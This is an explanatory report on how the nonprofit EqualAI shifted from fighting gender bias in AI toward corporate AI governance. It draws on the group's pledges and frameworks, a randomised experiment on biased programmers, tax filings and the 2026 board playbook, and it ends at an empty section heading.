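# EqualAI's move from reducing AI bias to corporate AI governance

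## What was EqualAI founded to do, and how did it expect to reduce bias?

EqualAI is a US nonprofit that Robert LoCascio, then chief executive of the software company LivePerson, launched in June 2018 to fight gender bias in artificial intelligence. Miriam Vogel, a former White House and Justice Department official, has led it since 2019, and LoCascio later left its board. EqualAI now describes its work as helping companies and institutions govern AI. This overlaps with the original aim but differs from it, because a company could govern its AI carefully for reasons unrelated to gender, or hire a gender-balanced team of engineers without keeping any record of what their software does.

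Algorithmic bias means systematic errors or unequal results in an AI system that disadvantage some groups of people. It often comes from data, because most AI systems learn by finding patterns in past examples and can learn past unfairness too. In a well-known case, Amazon's recruiting tool learned from historical records in which the company had mostly recruited men, and it favoured men too. According to a presentation on gender bias by the Babraham Institute (2020), a British research centre, Amazon could not fix the tool and dropped it.

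AI governance means the roles, rules, records and checks by which an organisation decides how to build, buy and use AI. *5 ways to avoid artificial intelligence bias with 'responsible AI'* (Firth-Butterfield and Vogel, 2022) describes what this involves. Leaders agree on principles and make one executive accountable for AI. Staff test systems at set stages and record what they find, including which groups are under-represented in the training data. Audits follow a set schedule, and a product that scores badly on a questionnaire goes to an ethics committee.

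### The launch in Cannes

EqualAI grew out of a complaint about voice assistants. In *Thousands of Sexist AI Bots Could Be Coming* (May 2018), LoCascio described overhearing his two-year-old daughter bark orders at Amazon's Alexa. All four major home assistants spoke with a female voice by default, and he feared that children would learn from them that women are subservient. He expected the problem to grow because brands were about to launch thousands of chat assistants. "The common thread is men," he wrote, noting that only one in five engineers at Facebook, Google and Microsoft were women and that men made up 83% of attendees at the main AI research conference in 2017. He called diversity "our best defense" against hidden biases.

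LoCascio had a commercial interest in the problem, because LivePerson sells the software brands use to chat with customers, and the bots that worried him were close to its own products. LivePerson was also already using one of the remedies he recommended, having contact-centre staff (65% of them women in the US) build bots alongside coders. This doesn't make his diagnosis wrong, but it may help explain why EqualAI spoke mainly to consumer brands in its first months, and much less to AI laboratories.

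He launched the initiative on 19 June 2018 at the Cannes International Festival of Creativity, the advertising industry's annual gathering. According to LivePerson's *Business Leaders Call For New Ethical Standards Within AI* (2018), it aimed to get brands to examine how they worked and to eradicate gender bias in the engineering of AI. Eleven people joined. The best known were Jimmy Wales, founder of Wikipedia, Arianna Huffington of the wellness company Thrive Global, Martha Lane Fox of the responsible-technology group Doteveryone, and Justine Cassell, an associate dean at Carnegie Mellon University's computer science school. The others were the founders and executives Damian Bradfield, Alex Depledge, Tabitha Goldstaub, Tristia Harrison, Sarah Wood and Debbie Wosskow, and the business-school professor Bettina Buechel.

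A day earlier, Cassell, Huffington and colleagues (2018) had argued in *The open letter* that the internet was unequal largely because organisations dominated by men had created it. They added that machines were learning from data that reflected old prejudices, and so associated "homemaker" with "woman" and "programmer" with "man". The five signatories, including LoCascio, wanted standards for making AI and a commitment to diversity among the people leading it.

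LivePerson also said that EqualAI would publish a report in September 2018 with "tangible and practical steps" for businesses that wanted to eliminate bias from AI. The report seems never to have appeared. EqualAI's *Blog* lists only other outlets' news stories between an August 2018 webinar and the announcement of Vogel's appointment that December, and it would be strange to leave out the one concrete product promised in the launch announcement. EqualAI later gave the title "Inaugural White Paper" to a governance guide, which Axios' *Practical steps for companies to do AI right* (2023) covered in October 2023. The title also suggests that there was no earlier report, but it isn't proof, since an organisation might publish a report and still call a later document its first white paper.

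### How bias gets into a product, on EqualAI's account

EqualAI's early statements, taken together, explain roughly how it expected to reduce bias. In this account, people have unconscious (or implicit) biases, which are associations about groups that influence their judgement without their awareness. The people who build AI are mostly men, so their products take on one group's blind spots, and nobody on the team is well placed to notice. The data also reflect past discrimination. The software then repeats these biases on a larger scale than any single recruiter or loan officer could, and users trust it because it looks neutral. EqualAI's remedy was to make executives aware of the problem, bring a wider range of people into AI jobs, and test products for any remaining bias.

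EqualAI's *Partner with us*, an undated campaign page, describes a plan that relied on education and "positive incentives". EqualAI would first raise awareness through a half-day workshop for senior executives and a legal-education course. Experts and businesses would then write standards for unbiased AI, and brands would commit to following them. The plan included no penalties, although EqualAI said elsewhere that it was also looking for regulatory and legislative solutions. Companies' incentive to take part was mostly their reputation. In a webinar recorded in EqualAI's *Understanding and preventing gender bias in AI* (2018), Cassell asked companies whether they wanted their brand to represent "old-fashioned, outdated and dangerous stereotypes".

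EqualAI's summary of the same webinar said that without a diverse group of people creating the datasets, "we are programming our own biases into these machines." This conflates the biases of the people who build a system with the biases already in their data. Amazon's hiring history was the result of years of decisions by people other than its engineers. A more diverse team of engineers with the same records would have found the same patterns, unless someone on the team had looked for the problem. Whether diverse teams do look for it is an empirical question, and in 2018 EqualAI mostly assumed that they do.

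Vogel's appointment fitted the emphasis on people's minds. According to LivePerson's *Former White House Official and Associate Deputy Attorney General Miriam Vogel* (2018), she had led a White House task force on equal pay and then the creation of implicit-bias training for federal law enforcement at the Justice Department. EqualAI's goal at this point was a framework for creating AI free of bias. It planned to reach that goal by supporting a pipeline of women into the field, a diverse workforce and new tools.

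Vogel's first letter as executive director, which EqualAI (2019) published on 15 February, also starts from implicit bias. She wrote that this bias is part of how humans function and helps people cross a street or respond to a threat, but that it shuts out people and ideas when nobody checks it. AI, she wrote, "provides a mirror into the people creating the codes". Her example was a human-resources department that uses software to sort through résumés and never sees good candidates because they are women or minorities. At a conference in Brooklyn, she said that women and minorities were not building AI and so popular products did not represent them, according to a news report reproduced by WestExec, the advisory firm where she was also general counsel.

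Most of the letter's agenda was to raise awareness through partnerships, hackathons, summits and social media. Vogel asked readers to sign up on the website, nominate their companies for advisory boards and spread the word. She also raised the question of which limits on AI the industry should impose on itself and which it should "ask government to mandate".

### Five steps and a pledge

EqualAI turned the theory into instructions in the EqualAI Framework. Vogel's 2019 letter already mentions the Framework's pillars, but the surviving early wording refers to software that decides who gets a ventilator, so it probably dates from 2020 or later. EqualAI offered it to companies committed to "reducing bias in your AI through responsible AI governance". Governance was in the vocabulary, then, well before it became the headline. It was the means, and less bias was the end. The five steps were:

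1. Invest in the pipeline. Companies should support groups such as AI4All and Girls Who Code, which bring a broader range of people into computing. EqualAI's reason was that homogeneous teams are more likely to generate biased algorithms.
2. Hire and promote with your values. Employers should train staff to recognise implicit bias in hiring and promotion, consider a broad mix of candidates, and keep humans involved wherever AI helps to choose.
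3. Evaluate your data. A company should find out what its AI learned from and how representative that was, then fill the gaps or at least tell users about them.
4. Test your AI. Checks should be routine, because a system that takes in new data can pick up new biases. EqualAI suggested bringing in outside experts such as the auditing firm ORCAA.
5. Redefine the team. Before release, people whom the team or the data under-represent should try the product.

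A company could correctly answer EqualAI's question about whether its data is representative and still build a biased system. Quartz's *How to fix bias in AI* (2020) points out that this can happen when some groups in the dataset are much smaller than others, because the algorithm gains the most accuracy by learning the majority's patterns.

In the last step, EqualAI told companies that the diversity of their current team was not their "ultimate fate", since they could bring in outsiders to test what the team had made. This remedy is much faster than the first one, because a girl who takes up coding this year will not be on the team that ships a product next year. By offering it, EqualAI also implicitly conceded that who builds a system does not fully determine how biased it is.

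The pledge that EqualAI (2020) posted on 12 August 2020, during the pandemic and the Black Lives Matter protests, went further in this direction. By then EqualAI's concern was discrimination in general, with race prominent. Signatories promised to test and retest their AI for "unconscious bias", especially in areas such as hiring, promotions, finance and health care. They also promised to take "appropriate, lawful action within my control" when they found harmful bias, and to ask vendors and partners to sign. *EqualAI Challenges Companies and Leaders to Pledge to Reduce Bias* (LivePerson, 2020) lists the first signatories as pymetrics, which matches people to jobs, the health insurer Humana, the delivery company Postmates, the IT firm Cognizant and LivePerson. Catalyst and All Raise, two groups that promote women in business, supported the pledge.

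None of the three promises is about hiring. Diverse teams are covered only in the preamble and through a general reference to the Framework as best practice. The promises don't require a signatory to publish a test result, meet any threshold or let an outsider check, and EqualAI invited companies to get in touch if they preferred to keep their commitment private. Vogel called for firmer commitments in an article she wrote the same year, Thrive Global's *COVID-19 Could Bring Bias in AI to Pandemic Level Crisis*. She wanted companies to confirm publicly that they had reviewed their AI and complied with anti-discrimination law, and the government to demand that assurance from firms that took federal relief money and used AI for critical purposes. She wrote that EqualAI was also working on a certification programme to verify that companies tested their AI thoroughly and routinely.

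### Biased programmers or biased data

If bias in software comes from the makeup of the team, then women, minority programmers and people with little implicit bias should write less biased software. *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) tested this in a randomised experiment with about 400 machine-learning engineers. Most were attending a university bootcamp, where the task was graded homework, and 60 were freelancers with more experience. About 71% were men, and only about 5% were Black or Latino.

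Every engineer had to write an algorithm that predicts a person's mathematical ability from the biographical details on a job application, and apply it to 20,000 people who were not in the training data. Those people had taken a standardised test for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, so the researchers knew their true scores and could see whom each algorithm misjudged. In total, there were 8.2 million predictions to assess. The researchers also had the algorithms score candidates who were identical except for gender.

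The researchers randomly assigned each engineer to one of four groups. One group received representative training data. The control group received data with a realistic flaw in who was included. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) call this a "dataset of convenience" in the plan they registered beforehand, meaning a sample of people who fit the stereotypes about who is good at maths. A third group received the flawed data and a simple reminder that algorithms can be biased. The fourth received the flawed data, the reminder and a short, jargon-free paper on how to correct for a skewed sample. The researchers also varied the rewards for accuracy within every group.

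Cowgill and colleagues found that biased data caused most of the biased predictions. About a third of the benefit of better data was indirect, because engineers who had it worked longer and responded more to incentives. The engineers' own characteristics mattered much less than we would expect from EqualAI's theory that bias in the builder's mind leads to bias in the product. The researchers found no evidence that women, minority engineers or those with low scores on a test of implicit bias about gender and careers wrote less biased code.

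Diversity did help in another way. Two men's algorithms tended to make the same mistakes, so averaging a man's and a woman's predictions gave better results than averaging two men's. This statistical benefit supports mixed teams even if women are no less biased than men. But the "teams" were only averages of separate algorithms, so the experiment didn't test whether colleagues working together would talk each other out of bad ideas.

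The results on awareness are worse for EqualAI, which had called awareness the first step. The reminder made algorithms more accurate, mainly by making their errors less scattered, but it did little to reduce bias, the tendency to err in one direction. The technical paper helped the engineers who understood it. Most did not follow its advice, and their algorithms were worse than those of engineers who had received only the reminder.

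It is uncertain how far these findings apply to companies, and the researchers warned that many of their results may be specific to the setting. Klein (2020), reporting on a talk by Cowgill in *Seeking More Objective AI Algorithms*, gave programmers a larger role. The data explained more of the bias, but programmers also contributed, because data, effort and incentives reinforce one another. The bigger limitation is that the engineers in the experiment were given both the problem and the data. In a company, somebody decides to give an assistant a woman's voice or to train a recruiting tool on old hiring records. LoCascio's complaint about Alexa concerned that kind of decision, and the experiment did not test whether a different team would have decided differently.

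Recent research looks more closely at those decisions, with softer evidence. *The role of team diversity in AI systems development* (2026) identifies six roles that diversity plays in recognising and reducing bias, and concludes that diverse teams are better placed to think through a system's wider social effects. For *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026), practitioners described warning signs ("smells", in programmers' slang) from their own work. Two of these would have been familiar to EqualAI in 2018: teams that lose sight of how varied their users are, and teams whose members have similar backgrounds. The practitioners stressed that diversity includes professional and lived experience as well as demographics. Accounts like these can explain how a mixed team might catch a problem, but not how often one does. Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons (2024), in *'It wasn't me'*,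 complained that researchers had neglected programmers in favour of data and technical fixes, and studied how programmers' social attitudes affect their intention to correct bias. That intention doesn't guarantee corrected code, as the engineers who ignored the technical paper showed.

Of EqualAI's five steps, the experiment most directly supports the one on data. The evidence that pipeline and hiring programmes reduce bias in software comes mainly from practitioners' accounts and the averaging result, though these programmes may be worth having for other reasons, such as fairness to the people who want the jobs. Testing was not one of the treatments, but the researchers used it to find the bias. They ran each finished algorithm on people whose true scores they knew and changed only the gender, which is close to what EqualAI was asking companies to do with their own products.

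## When and why did the mission widen?

Governance had become EqualAI's main work by early 2022, well before ChatGPT's release that November. The word "bias" stayed in EqualAI's descriptions of itself for longer, but it was disappearing by May 2024. By January 2025, the stated aim was governance that helps companies innovate and adopt AI. EqualAI has said a good deal about why governance matters but apparently nothing about why it stopped mentioning bias, so any explanation of that change is partly inference.

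### Governance before ChatGPT

In *Testimony of Miriam Vogel*, Vogel (2021) told a US House task force that EqualAI began with "the express purpose of reducing unconscious bias in AI systems". It pursued this by helping organisations establish "responsible AI governance". She said that twenty years earlier, most companies hadn't realised they needed a plan for cybersecurity breaches. Now they had to accept that they were "effectively AI companies", because they used AI to hire, lend or make decisions about health care, and she wanted them to have a similar plan for discrimination. She also supported mandates for auditable AI in such uses, and routine external audits with public results, which the 2020 pledge had not required.

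EqualAI's governance advice seems to have grown out of one step of its older Framework. In the testimony, Vogel used the step on testing to list what responsible governance includes, from deciding which biases to test for to putting one person in charge. Three months later, *Board Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Oversight* (Eccles and Vogel, 2022) made a similar list of five practices its main advice to company directors, with routine audits as a separate item. It mentioned the Framework's five steps, including the pipeline and hiring, only under the first item, as one of several frameworks a company could use.

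Vogel and Robert Eccles, who teaches management at Oxford, warned that companies risked "massive liability" and that directors might face lawsuits themselves if they failed to monitor AI. They cited a survey by the credit-scoring company FICO and the research firm Corinium, in which only a fifth of companies monitored the fairness and ethics of the models they were using. The article still treated bias as the main harm. It advised directors to learn how widespread AI bias already was and how it gets into systems before drawing up a plan. Its examples included mortgage algorithms that use proxies for race and medical AI that led to unequal care.

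All five practices appear again in Firth-Butterfield and Vogel's July 2022 article, published by the World Economic Forum. The headline is about ways to avoid bias, but the text doesn't mention bias until the last paragraph. They still recommended a diverse team, but the members they listed were engineers, ethicists, designers, lawyers and salespeople, so they were mostly asking for a mix of professions. They also pointed out that audits leave a record that could help a company in a lawsuit.

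The Badge Program, EqualAI's training course in AI governance for senior executives, is older than both articles. Vogel told Congress in October 2021 that EqualAI had "just launched" it with the World Economic Forum. The certification scheme she had described in 2020 was supposed to verify that companies tested their AI. The badge instead certifies that an executive has learned best practices, whether or not the executive's employer follows them.

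EqualAI's governance course for executives also continued to cover bias for some time. For the group that was due to start in September 2023, ten months after ChatGPT appeared, EqualAI listed seven sessions, four of them with "bias" in the title. One was about how classism, racism and sexism carry over into AI. In another, responsible-AI leaders from Google and Microsoft were to present tools for detecting bias.

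### How EqualAI described itself

Vogel's speaker biographies are a useful record of EqualAI's changing purpose because each describes that purpose in one sentence and the surrounding text varies little. The oldest version is probably the one in *Miriam Vogel* from Brookings, a think tank, and *Miriam Vogel* from MSI, a marketing research institute. Both describe the National AI Advisory Committee, a federal body that Vogel chaired from May 2022, as "recently launched". *Miriam Vogel* from AHIP, the US health insurers' association, was online by May 2024. D.C. Bar's *Miriam Vogel* dates from 2025, after she had stopped chairing the committee. Women Business Collaborative's *Miriam Vogel* is undated, and only its wording suggests that it came between MSI's and AHIP's.

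Other wordings of the mission come from LivePerson's announcements and EqualAI's (2025) press release of 28 January. Another comes from EqualAI's undated page *Our mission is to work with companies, policy makers and experts*, which shares whole sentences with Vogel's testimony and so probably dates from around 2021.

| Date | EqualAI's stated purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | "identify and prevent gender bias and encourage diversity" in AI development | LivePerson |
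| August 2020 | "reducing unconscious bias" in the development and use of AI | LivePerson |
| Probably around 2021 | reducing "unconscious bias and other harms" | EqualAI |
| Soon after May 2022 | "reduce unconscious bias" and "promote responsible AI governance" | Brookings, MSI |
| Between May 2022 and early 2025 | "reduce bias and other harms" and promote governance | Women Business Collaborative |
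| By May 2024 | "reduce harms" and promote governance | AHIP |
| January 2025 | governance frameworks that "foster innovation and enable responsible AI adoption" | EqualAI |
| 2025 | governance "in support of innovation and broader AI adoption" | D.C. Bar |

The big change in EqualAI's mission was that it stopped naming bias as one of the harms. The mission probably already included other harms before ChatGPT. "Harms" still covers bias, but a newcomer would no longer guess that EqualAI had started with it.

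The D.C. Bar's 2025 biography is also wrong about EqualAI's history. It describes EqualAI as a nonprofit "created to help companies" and other institutions govern AI in support of innovation, but Vogel had given Congress a different founding purpose four years earlier.

EqualAI's website changed more slowly. EqualAI still invited companies to join "the effort to reduce bias in AI systems" on a home page advertising its 2024 summit. In an unofficial copy of a later home page, the invitation is to help reduce "harms" instead, under the heading "Building Trust in AI". EqualAI seems to have used both wordings for part of 2024, so it's hard to put a single date on the change.

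### The tax returns and the business league

US nonprofits report their mission to the tax authority each year on Form 990. EqualAI's return for 2022, according to Intellispect, a website that compiles such data, said its mission was to make safe and responsible AI more widely available and to "reduce bias in such systems". Its primary activity was helping businesses notice and reduce bias. In the return for 2024, according to Siviq, a similar website, the mission was to serve the "common interest" of companies that build or use AI, through wider "awareness and alignment on AI governance". Both versions end with the same wording about standard setting, policy solutions and other measures, so EqualAI apparently edited the old statement and probably removed the mention of bias deliberately.

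The new mission wording first appeared in EqualAI's return for either 2023 or 2024. Organisations complete these returns after the year ends, so EqualAI still used "reduce bias" in a document it filed in 2023 or later, when ChatGPT was already famous. If the new wording first appeared in the return for 2024, EqualAI filed that return after the change of president in January 2025.

The phrase "common interest" comes from tax law. EqualAI is a business league, a nonprofit that is tax-exempt under section 501(c)(6) of the tax code and promotes the common interests of a line of business. Chambers of commerce and trade associations have the same status. A charity under section 501(c)(3) has to serve the public, and its donors can deduct their gifts, but donors to a business league cannot. EqualAI was already a business league in 2022, when its mission still included reducing bias.

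EqualAI also controls a charity, the EqualAI Charitable Foundation. Holdings' *Equalai Charitable Foundation* lists the foundation as tax-exempt since May 2023, with annual revenue of about $300,000. Charity Navigator's *Equalai Charitable Foundation* describes its mission as public education about "safe and effective ways" to use AI and does not mention bias, so the work on bias does not appear to have moved there. The two organisations share staff and premises, and at the end of 2024 the foundation owed EqualAI $55,801 for shared costs.

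Companies pay for most of what the league does. Siviq reports that the league's 2024 revenue was $542,701, including $500,000 in membership dues and only $15,000 in Badge Program fees. Dues probably cover some of the training, since members get reserved places on the course. Expenses were $823,431, and the resulting deficit of $280,730 reduced net assets to $380,829, which another deficit of that size would cut to about $100,000.

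Revenue had hardly changed since 2022, when it was $563,024, but expenses had risen from $139,930. Most of the increase was in pay. In 2022 the league reported no compensation for Vogel and $17,000 in other wages, but in 2024 it had five employees and spent $623,030 on salaries and benefits.

EqualAI's board also changed in 2024. LoCascio and Monica Greenberg left on 24 October. EqualAI's *Leadership*, an earlier list of the board, describes Greenberg as LivePerson's general counsel, so LivePerson, which had launched EqualAI, apparently no longer had anyone on the board. The secretary and the treasurer had left in June and September. By the end of the year, two directors from member or technology companies held those posts, Kathy Baxter of Salesforce and Reggie Townsend of the software firm SAS. EqualAI gave no reasons for the departures in the return. They can't have caused the first change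 in wording, because AHIP's version without "bias" was already online in May.

### AI literacy

EqualAI most recently widened its audience on 28 January 2025, when it announced an AI literacy initiative for teachers, policymakers and the general public as well as companies. AI literacy means the knowledge people need to use AI with confidence and judge what it produces. EqualAI planned a podcast series, a collection of resources on its website, meetings of experts and more workshops like the ones it already ran for congressional staff. Vogel co-hosted the podcast with Rosalind Wiseman, author of *Queen Bees and Wannabes*. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation paid for part of the initiative.

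EqualAI then took it around the country. *It Takes All of Us* (Vogel, 2025) describes an event in Chattanooga, Tennessee, about what schools, businesses and communities need to thrive with AI. The tour led to a summit on 15 September 2026, which Georgetown Law's *Preparing America for the AI Economy* (2026) advertised as a way to turn the tour's lessons into "actionable next steps". In May 2026, EqualAI had hosted Keith Sonderling, the acting labour secretary. He had given advice about AI in hiring on EqualAI's podcast in 2022, when he was a commissioner at the federal agency that enforces the law against job discrimination.

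Education was already part of EqualAI's plan in 2018, when it wanted executives to learn that their products might be biased. It now hopes education will lead to more use of AI. ASU+GSV Summit's *Miriam Vogel*, a recent biography from an education conference, describes EqualAI as an organisation that "enables broader AI adoption through AI literacy". Literacy and adoption can conflict, because someone who learns how a résumé-screening tool works may reasonably decide not to buy it.

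### Explanations for the change

At least in 2021, EqualAI said it worked on governance because governance is how a company reduces bias. A company is unlikely to find bias reliably if nobody has the job of looking for it, so this reason fits the Badge Program and the two articles from 2022. It doesn't explain why EqualAI dropped bias from its mission statement, since an organization can find a better way to reach a goal and still state the goal.

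Generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, gave EqualAI a reason to discuss harm more broadly. A chatbot can invent facts or leak a company's secrets without disadvantaging any particular group. But Vogel had already discussed GPT-3, a text generator released two years before ChatGPT, in both her testimony and her article with Eccles. She described its faults as "problematic biases", including its stories about sexual encounters with children, which is quite a broad use of the word "bias". EqualAI also kept "reduce bias" in its mission after ChatGPT's release. ChatGPT may have sped up the change, but EqualAI's programme was already focused on governance by then.

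A fair amount of evidence suggests that members wanted the change, but it is circumstantial. Dues made up 92% of revenue in 2024, and voting members elect the board. EqualAI's *Membership* names Amazon's cloud business AWS, PepsiCo, Starbucks and Verizon among the members. It invites companies to help reduce bias, but the statement they sign up to covers governance, trust and the NIST AI Risk Management Framework (voluntary US government guidance) and doesn't mention bias.

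Vogel has openly made a commercial case for AI governance. In Partnership on AI's *5 Questions with EqualAI's President & CEO Miriam Vogel*, she predicted that companies would come to see governance as "competitive infrastructure" instead of a compliance function. EqualAI's *AI Governance Playbook* (2026) promises boards a "competitive advantage". Still, no member seems to have publicly asked EqualAI to drop bias from its mission, and the league took in slightly more money in 2022, when its mission mentioned bias, than in 2024, when it didn't.

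EqualAI's legal form only partly explains the change. It probably accounts for the words "common interest", and EqualAI may have wanted to divide the work more clearly once it had a charity for public education. But EqualAI was a business league with an anti-bias mission in 2022, so the law evidently didn't force the change. Tax law also wouldn't have affected what Vogel's hosts printed in their event programmes.

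US politics fits the last step better than the earlier ones. President Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and immediately began to dismantle federal diversity programmes, which made "unconscious bias" an awkward phrase for a Washington organisation to advertise. EqualAI issued its press release about innovation and adoption eight days later. The initiative already had a grant and a guest list that included a Republican senator, so EqualAI had probably been preparing it for longer than that, but it could have adjusted the wording after the November election. The election and its aftermath cannot explain AHIP's version, which no longer mentioned "bias" six months before the vote.

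But political pressure could have begun earlier. Conservative Daily News' *Biden AI Chair Champions Regulation And Mandated Gov Intervention For 'Inclusivity'*, which appears to date from 2023, put both "inclusivity" and "unconscious bias" in quotation marks. Vogel was then chairing a committee that advised the president, and she may have had reason to prefer more neutral language well before 2025, though EqualAI has not said so.

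## What does EqualAI now ask companies to do, and where does generative AI fit?

EqualAI's advice has changed less than its mission statement. EqualAI still wants companies to put someone in charge of AI, test their systems and keep records, much as Vogel told Congress in 2021. But it now puts less emphasis on bias, and its 2026 guide for company boards doesn't mention generative AI. Vogel has spoken about generative AI elsewhere, and more recently about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. She has mostly argued that they make the same practices more urgent.

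### The 2023 framework

EqualAI published its governance framework in October 2023, in what it called its first white paper. Executives from Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Salesforce, Amazon Web Services, Verizon, SAS, PepsiCo, LivePerson and the defence company Northrop Grumman co-wrote it, according to Crouse's *EqualAI Releases 11 Principles for Responsible AI Governance* (2023). They drew on the Badge Program, and Axios described the result as a collection of the most effective techniques participants had used. Neither article mentions any measurements, so "effective" probably meant that the participants thought the techniques worked.

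Under the framework's six "pillars", a company agrees on its values and principles, sets clear lines of responsibility, documents its work and defines its processes. It also arranges reviews that include people from under-represented and marginalised communities, and uses metrics and monitoring to re-evaluate its systems.

The 11 principles include qualities that a system or company should have, such as privacy, transparency and robustness, and things that a company should do, such as professional development and involving employees. One principle is ongoing human oversight while AI makes decisions. The principle that comes closest to naming bias is to "prioritize fairness through accountability".

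EqualAI's most concrete suggestion was to make one senior executive ultimately responsible for AI governance and have a committee hold that person to account. This addresses a common problem in large organisations, where the product team, the lawyers and the vendor may each assume that another has checked the system. EqualAI also suggested linking pay and promotion to work that reduces AI risk.

EqualAI told companies to build a culture of responsible governance rather than aim for "zero risk", which it considered impossible. This is sensible, because a company that tolerated no risk would have to give up AI or pretend that it had no problems. But EqualAI leaves the company to decide how much risk is acceptable, and the company's interests may differ from those of the people affected. When an employer automates hiring, for example, it gets the savings, while applicants bear much of the harm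 from mistaken rejections.

Another objection came from Axios, which said that more than 40 other organisations, frameworks and policy papers already covered this ground, and that EqualAI's paper could complement them "or simply add to the clutter". Vogel replied, in effect, that existing guidance left out too much practical detail. She said the NIST AI Risk Management Framework did much to help companies put principles into practice, but didn't take them the whole way. Her answer is plausible for NIST, a US standards agency that writes for organisations of every kind. It's less convincing for the large technology companies' own policies, since some of those companies helped write EqualAI's paper.

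### Good AI hygiene and the impact assessment

Vogel calls the routine part of this work "good AI hygiene". Firth-Butterfield and Vogel used the phrase for regular testing during development, deployment and use, with the tests updated as the system changes. In a spring 2024 episode of the podcast Pondering AI, *Policy and Practice with Miriam Vogel*, she also included an accountable person and a record of what the company had tested, when, and for which users. The record helps the company work out "for whom could this fail". For instance, if a company has tested a voice assistant only on native English speakers, the record will show that nobody knows how well it works for anyone else.

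EqualAI also offers an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a tool for working out what harm a system might do. EqualAI launched it in March 2023 to help organisations follow NIST's guidance on "identifying and managing bias" (EqualAI, 2023). EqualAI now describes it, without mentioning bias, as a systematic evaluation that fits the NIST framework as a whole.

### Four steps for boards

In January 2026 EqualAI addressed company directors in EqualAI's *AI Governance Playbook for Boards*, which includes endorsements from two partners at the law firm WilmerHale. Directors don't test software themselves, so most of the advice concerns what they should make sure that managers do. It has four steps:

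1. Discovery and assessment. The company makes an inventory of its AI in every department, including tools that staff use without permission. It then classifies each use by risk. A use may be "high risk" if it affects important decisions about education, employment, financial services, housing, health care or legal services.
2. Governance architecture. The board decides who will oversee AI. Existing reporting channels may be enough for a company that uses little of it. A company that relies on AI might create a committee, elect directors who understand the technology or appoint a chief AI officer.
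3. AI protocols. The company checks that it has policies on matters such as who makes decisions about risk, what each system is for, whether to deploy it, and how to monitor and retire it.
4. Training. Employees learn what they need for their roles, and directors get expert briefings. Employees and consumers also get a way to report concerns, and directors can discuss AI without managers in the room.

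The third step follows the NIST framework, which Congress ordered and NIST published in January 2023. It has four functions. "Govern" means setting policies and responsibilities. "Map" means working out what a system is for and whom it could affect, starting with whether AI is the right solution. "Measure" means testing and tracking the risks, and "manage" means deciding what to do about them, which can include shutting the system down. EqualAI recommends the framework to boards partly because some state laws refer to it.

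EqualAI lists about fifteen protocols under these functions and describes every one as a policy, including policies for monitoring, reporting errors and requiring impact assessments. A board could therefore have all the policies in writing while nobody did the monitoring. The step on board structure offers some protection because it calls for directors to ask whether managers report to them regularly and whether those reports include warning signs.

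### A résumé-screening tool under both frameworks

Suppose a retailer buys software to rank applicants for store-manager jobs, and the software learned from ten years of decisions in which employers mostly hired men.

Under the early bias framework, the retailer would start by asking, as EqualAI suggested, how representative the dataset was, whether the model accounted for biases and how accurate its predictions were. Answering the first question should reveal the shortage of women. The retailer would then test the rankings for bias, perhaps by submitting pairs of résumés that differed only in the applicant's gender, and repeat the test regularly. People from groups missing from the data would try the tool before release. Recruiters would stay involved in each decision and make sure the candidates were a broad mix. The step on supporting girls who code would not affect this tool.

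The 2026 playbook starts earlier, with finding the software. Résumé screening is the first item on EqualAI's list of internal uses of AI. Vogel told Pondering AI that companies often said they didn't use AI, so she sent them to ask their human-resources teams, and "100% of the time" they found some. The retailer would probably classify the tool as high-risk because it affects employment. The retailer would make senior leaders responsible for the risk, document how the tool complies with anti-discrimination law, specify what recruiters must decide themselves, assess the effects on individuals and formally decide whether to go ahead. It would also need policies on the vendor, errors and withdrawing the tool.

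These additions would catch failures that the bias framework could miss. A retailer might have tested its official software carefully while a regional manager used a different product that head office didn't know about. If a test found that the official software ranked women lower, the bias framework didn't establish who had the authority to switch it off.

The comparison between groups became less prominent. The playbook refers to anti-discrimination law and to including "diverse perspectives" in design and evaluation, but it mentions bias itself only in the marketing advice, which includes disclosing "potential biases". Directors could go through all four steps, see a single figure for the tool's overall accuracy and never learn that it worked worse for women. A guide for boards isn't a testing manual, though, and EqualAI refers readers to its checklist and impact assessment for the details.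 A retailer that used those would be more likely to compare the groups. Rejected applicants also have no obvious way to complain, since the reporting channels are for employees and consumers.

### Why companies may not follow the advice

EqualAI's members and guests described some of the obstacles at its 2024 summit, held with the research organisation RAND. *Steps Toward AI Governance* (Yeung, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which Vogel co-wrote, summarises the discussions. Participants were unsure how rigorous external evaluations of AI models were, and found that different uses and levels of risk made common standards harder to apply. They also said that misaligned goals within a company discouraged investment in governance. The retailer would face similar problems. The vendor might have tested its software on applicants from another industry, and a hiring manager with vacancies to fill has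 little reason to delay the software for another test.

Between July and September 2023, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science in companies, government, universities and nonprofits for *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024). The most common obstacle, raised by 13 of them, was tension between responsible AI and making money. Seven said that their organisations saw governance as a cost because it slowed development. These answers cast some doubt on EqualAI's claim that governance helps companies innovate, at least in the short term. The sample was small, and the researchers deliberately chose people likely to be active in responsible AI, so less interested colleagues might have been more sceptical.

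The interviews partly support EqualAI's advice on structure. Ten people said that AI governance worked best when it fitted into an organisation's existing methods, which the playbook also suggests for companies that use little AI. Six stressed the importance of support from leaders. But those who discussed giving one person the power to approve algorithms saw serious drawbacks, because that person might know too little, have too much work or a conflict of interest, or leave a gap when they changed jobs. They generally preferred a committee of experts. EqualAI's 2023 arrangement, an executive accountable to a committee, avoids some of these problems if the committee has real power, but three of the eight review boards in the study had no say over whether a project went ahead.

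Nearly all the interviewees struggled to define success. Some boards counted reviews, approvals or registered tools, but none had a clear threshold for success. One interviewee suggested a strong brand and not getting sued. Success is hard to measure because good governance prevents incidents, and nobody can easily count incidents that didn't happen. Interviewees also worried that companies would cut governance staff early because their work didn't show up in the usual performance figures.

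Governance has become more common since those interviews. The privacy professionals' association IAPP reports that the share of businesses with no responsible-AI policy fell from 24% to 11% in 2025, and that AI governance roles grew by 17% over a year. Those figures don't measure whether the policies work, and four of Hadley and colleagues' interviewees doubted that policies would achieve much without a way to enforce them.

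### Generative AI and agents

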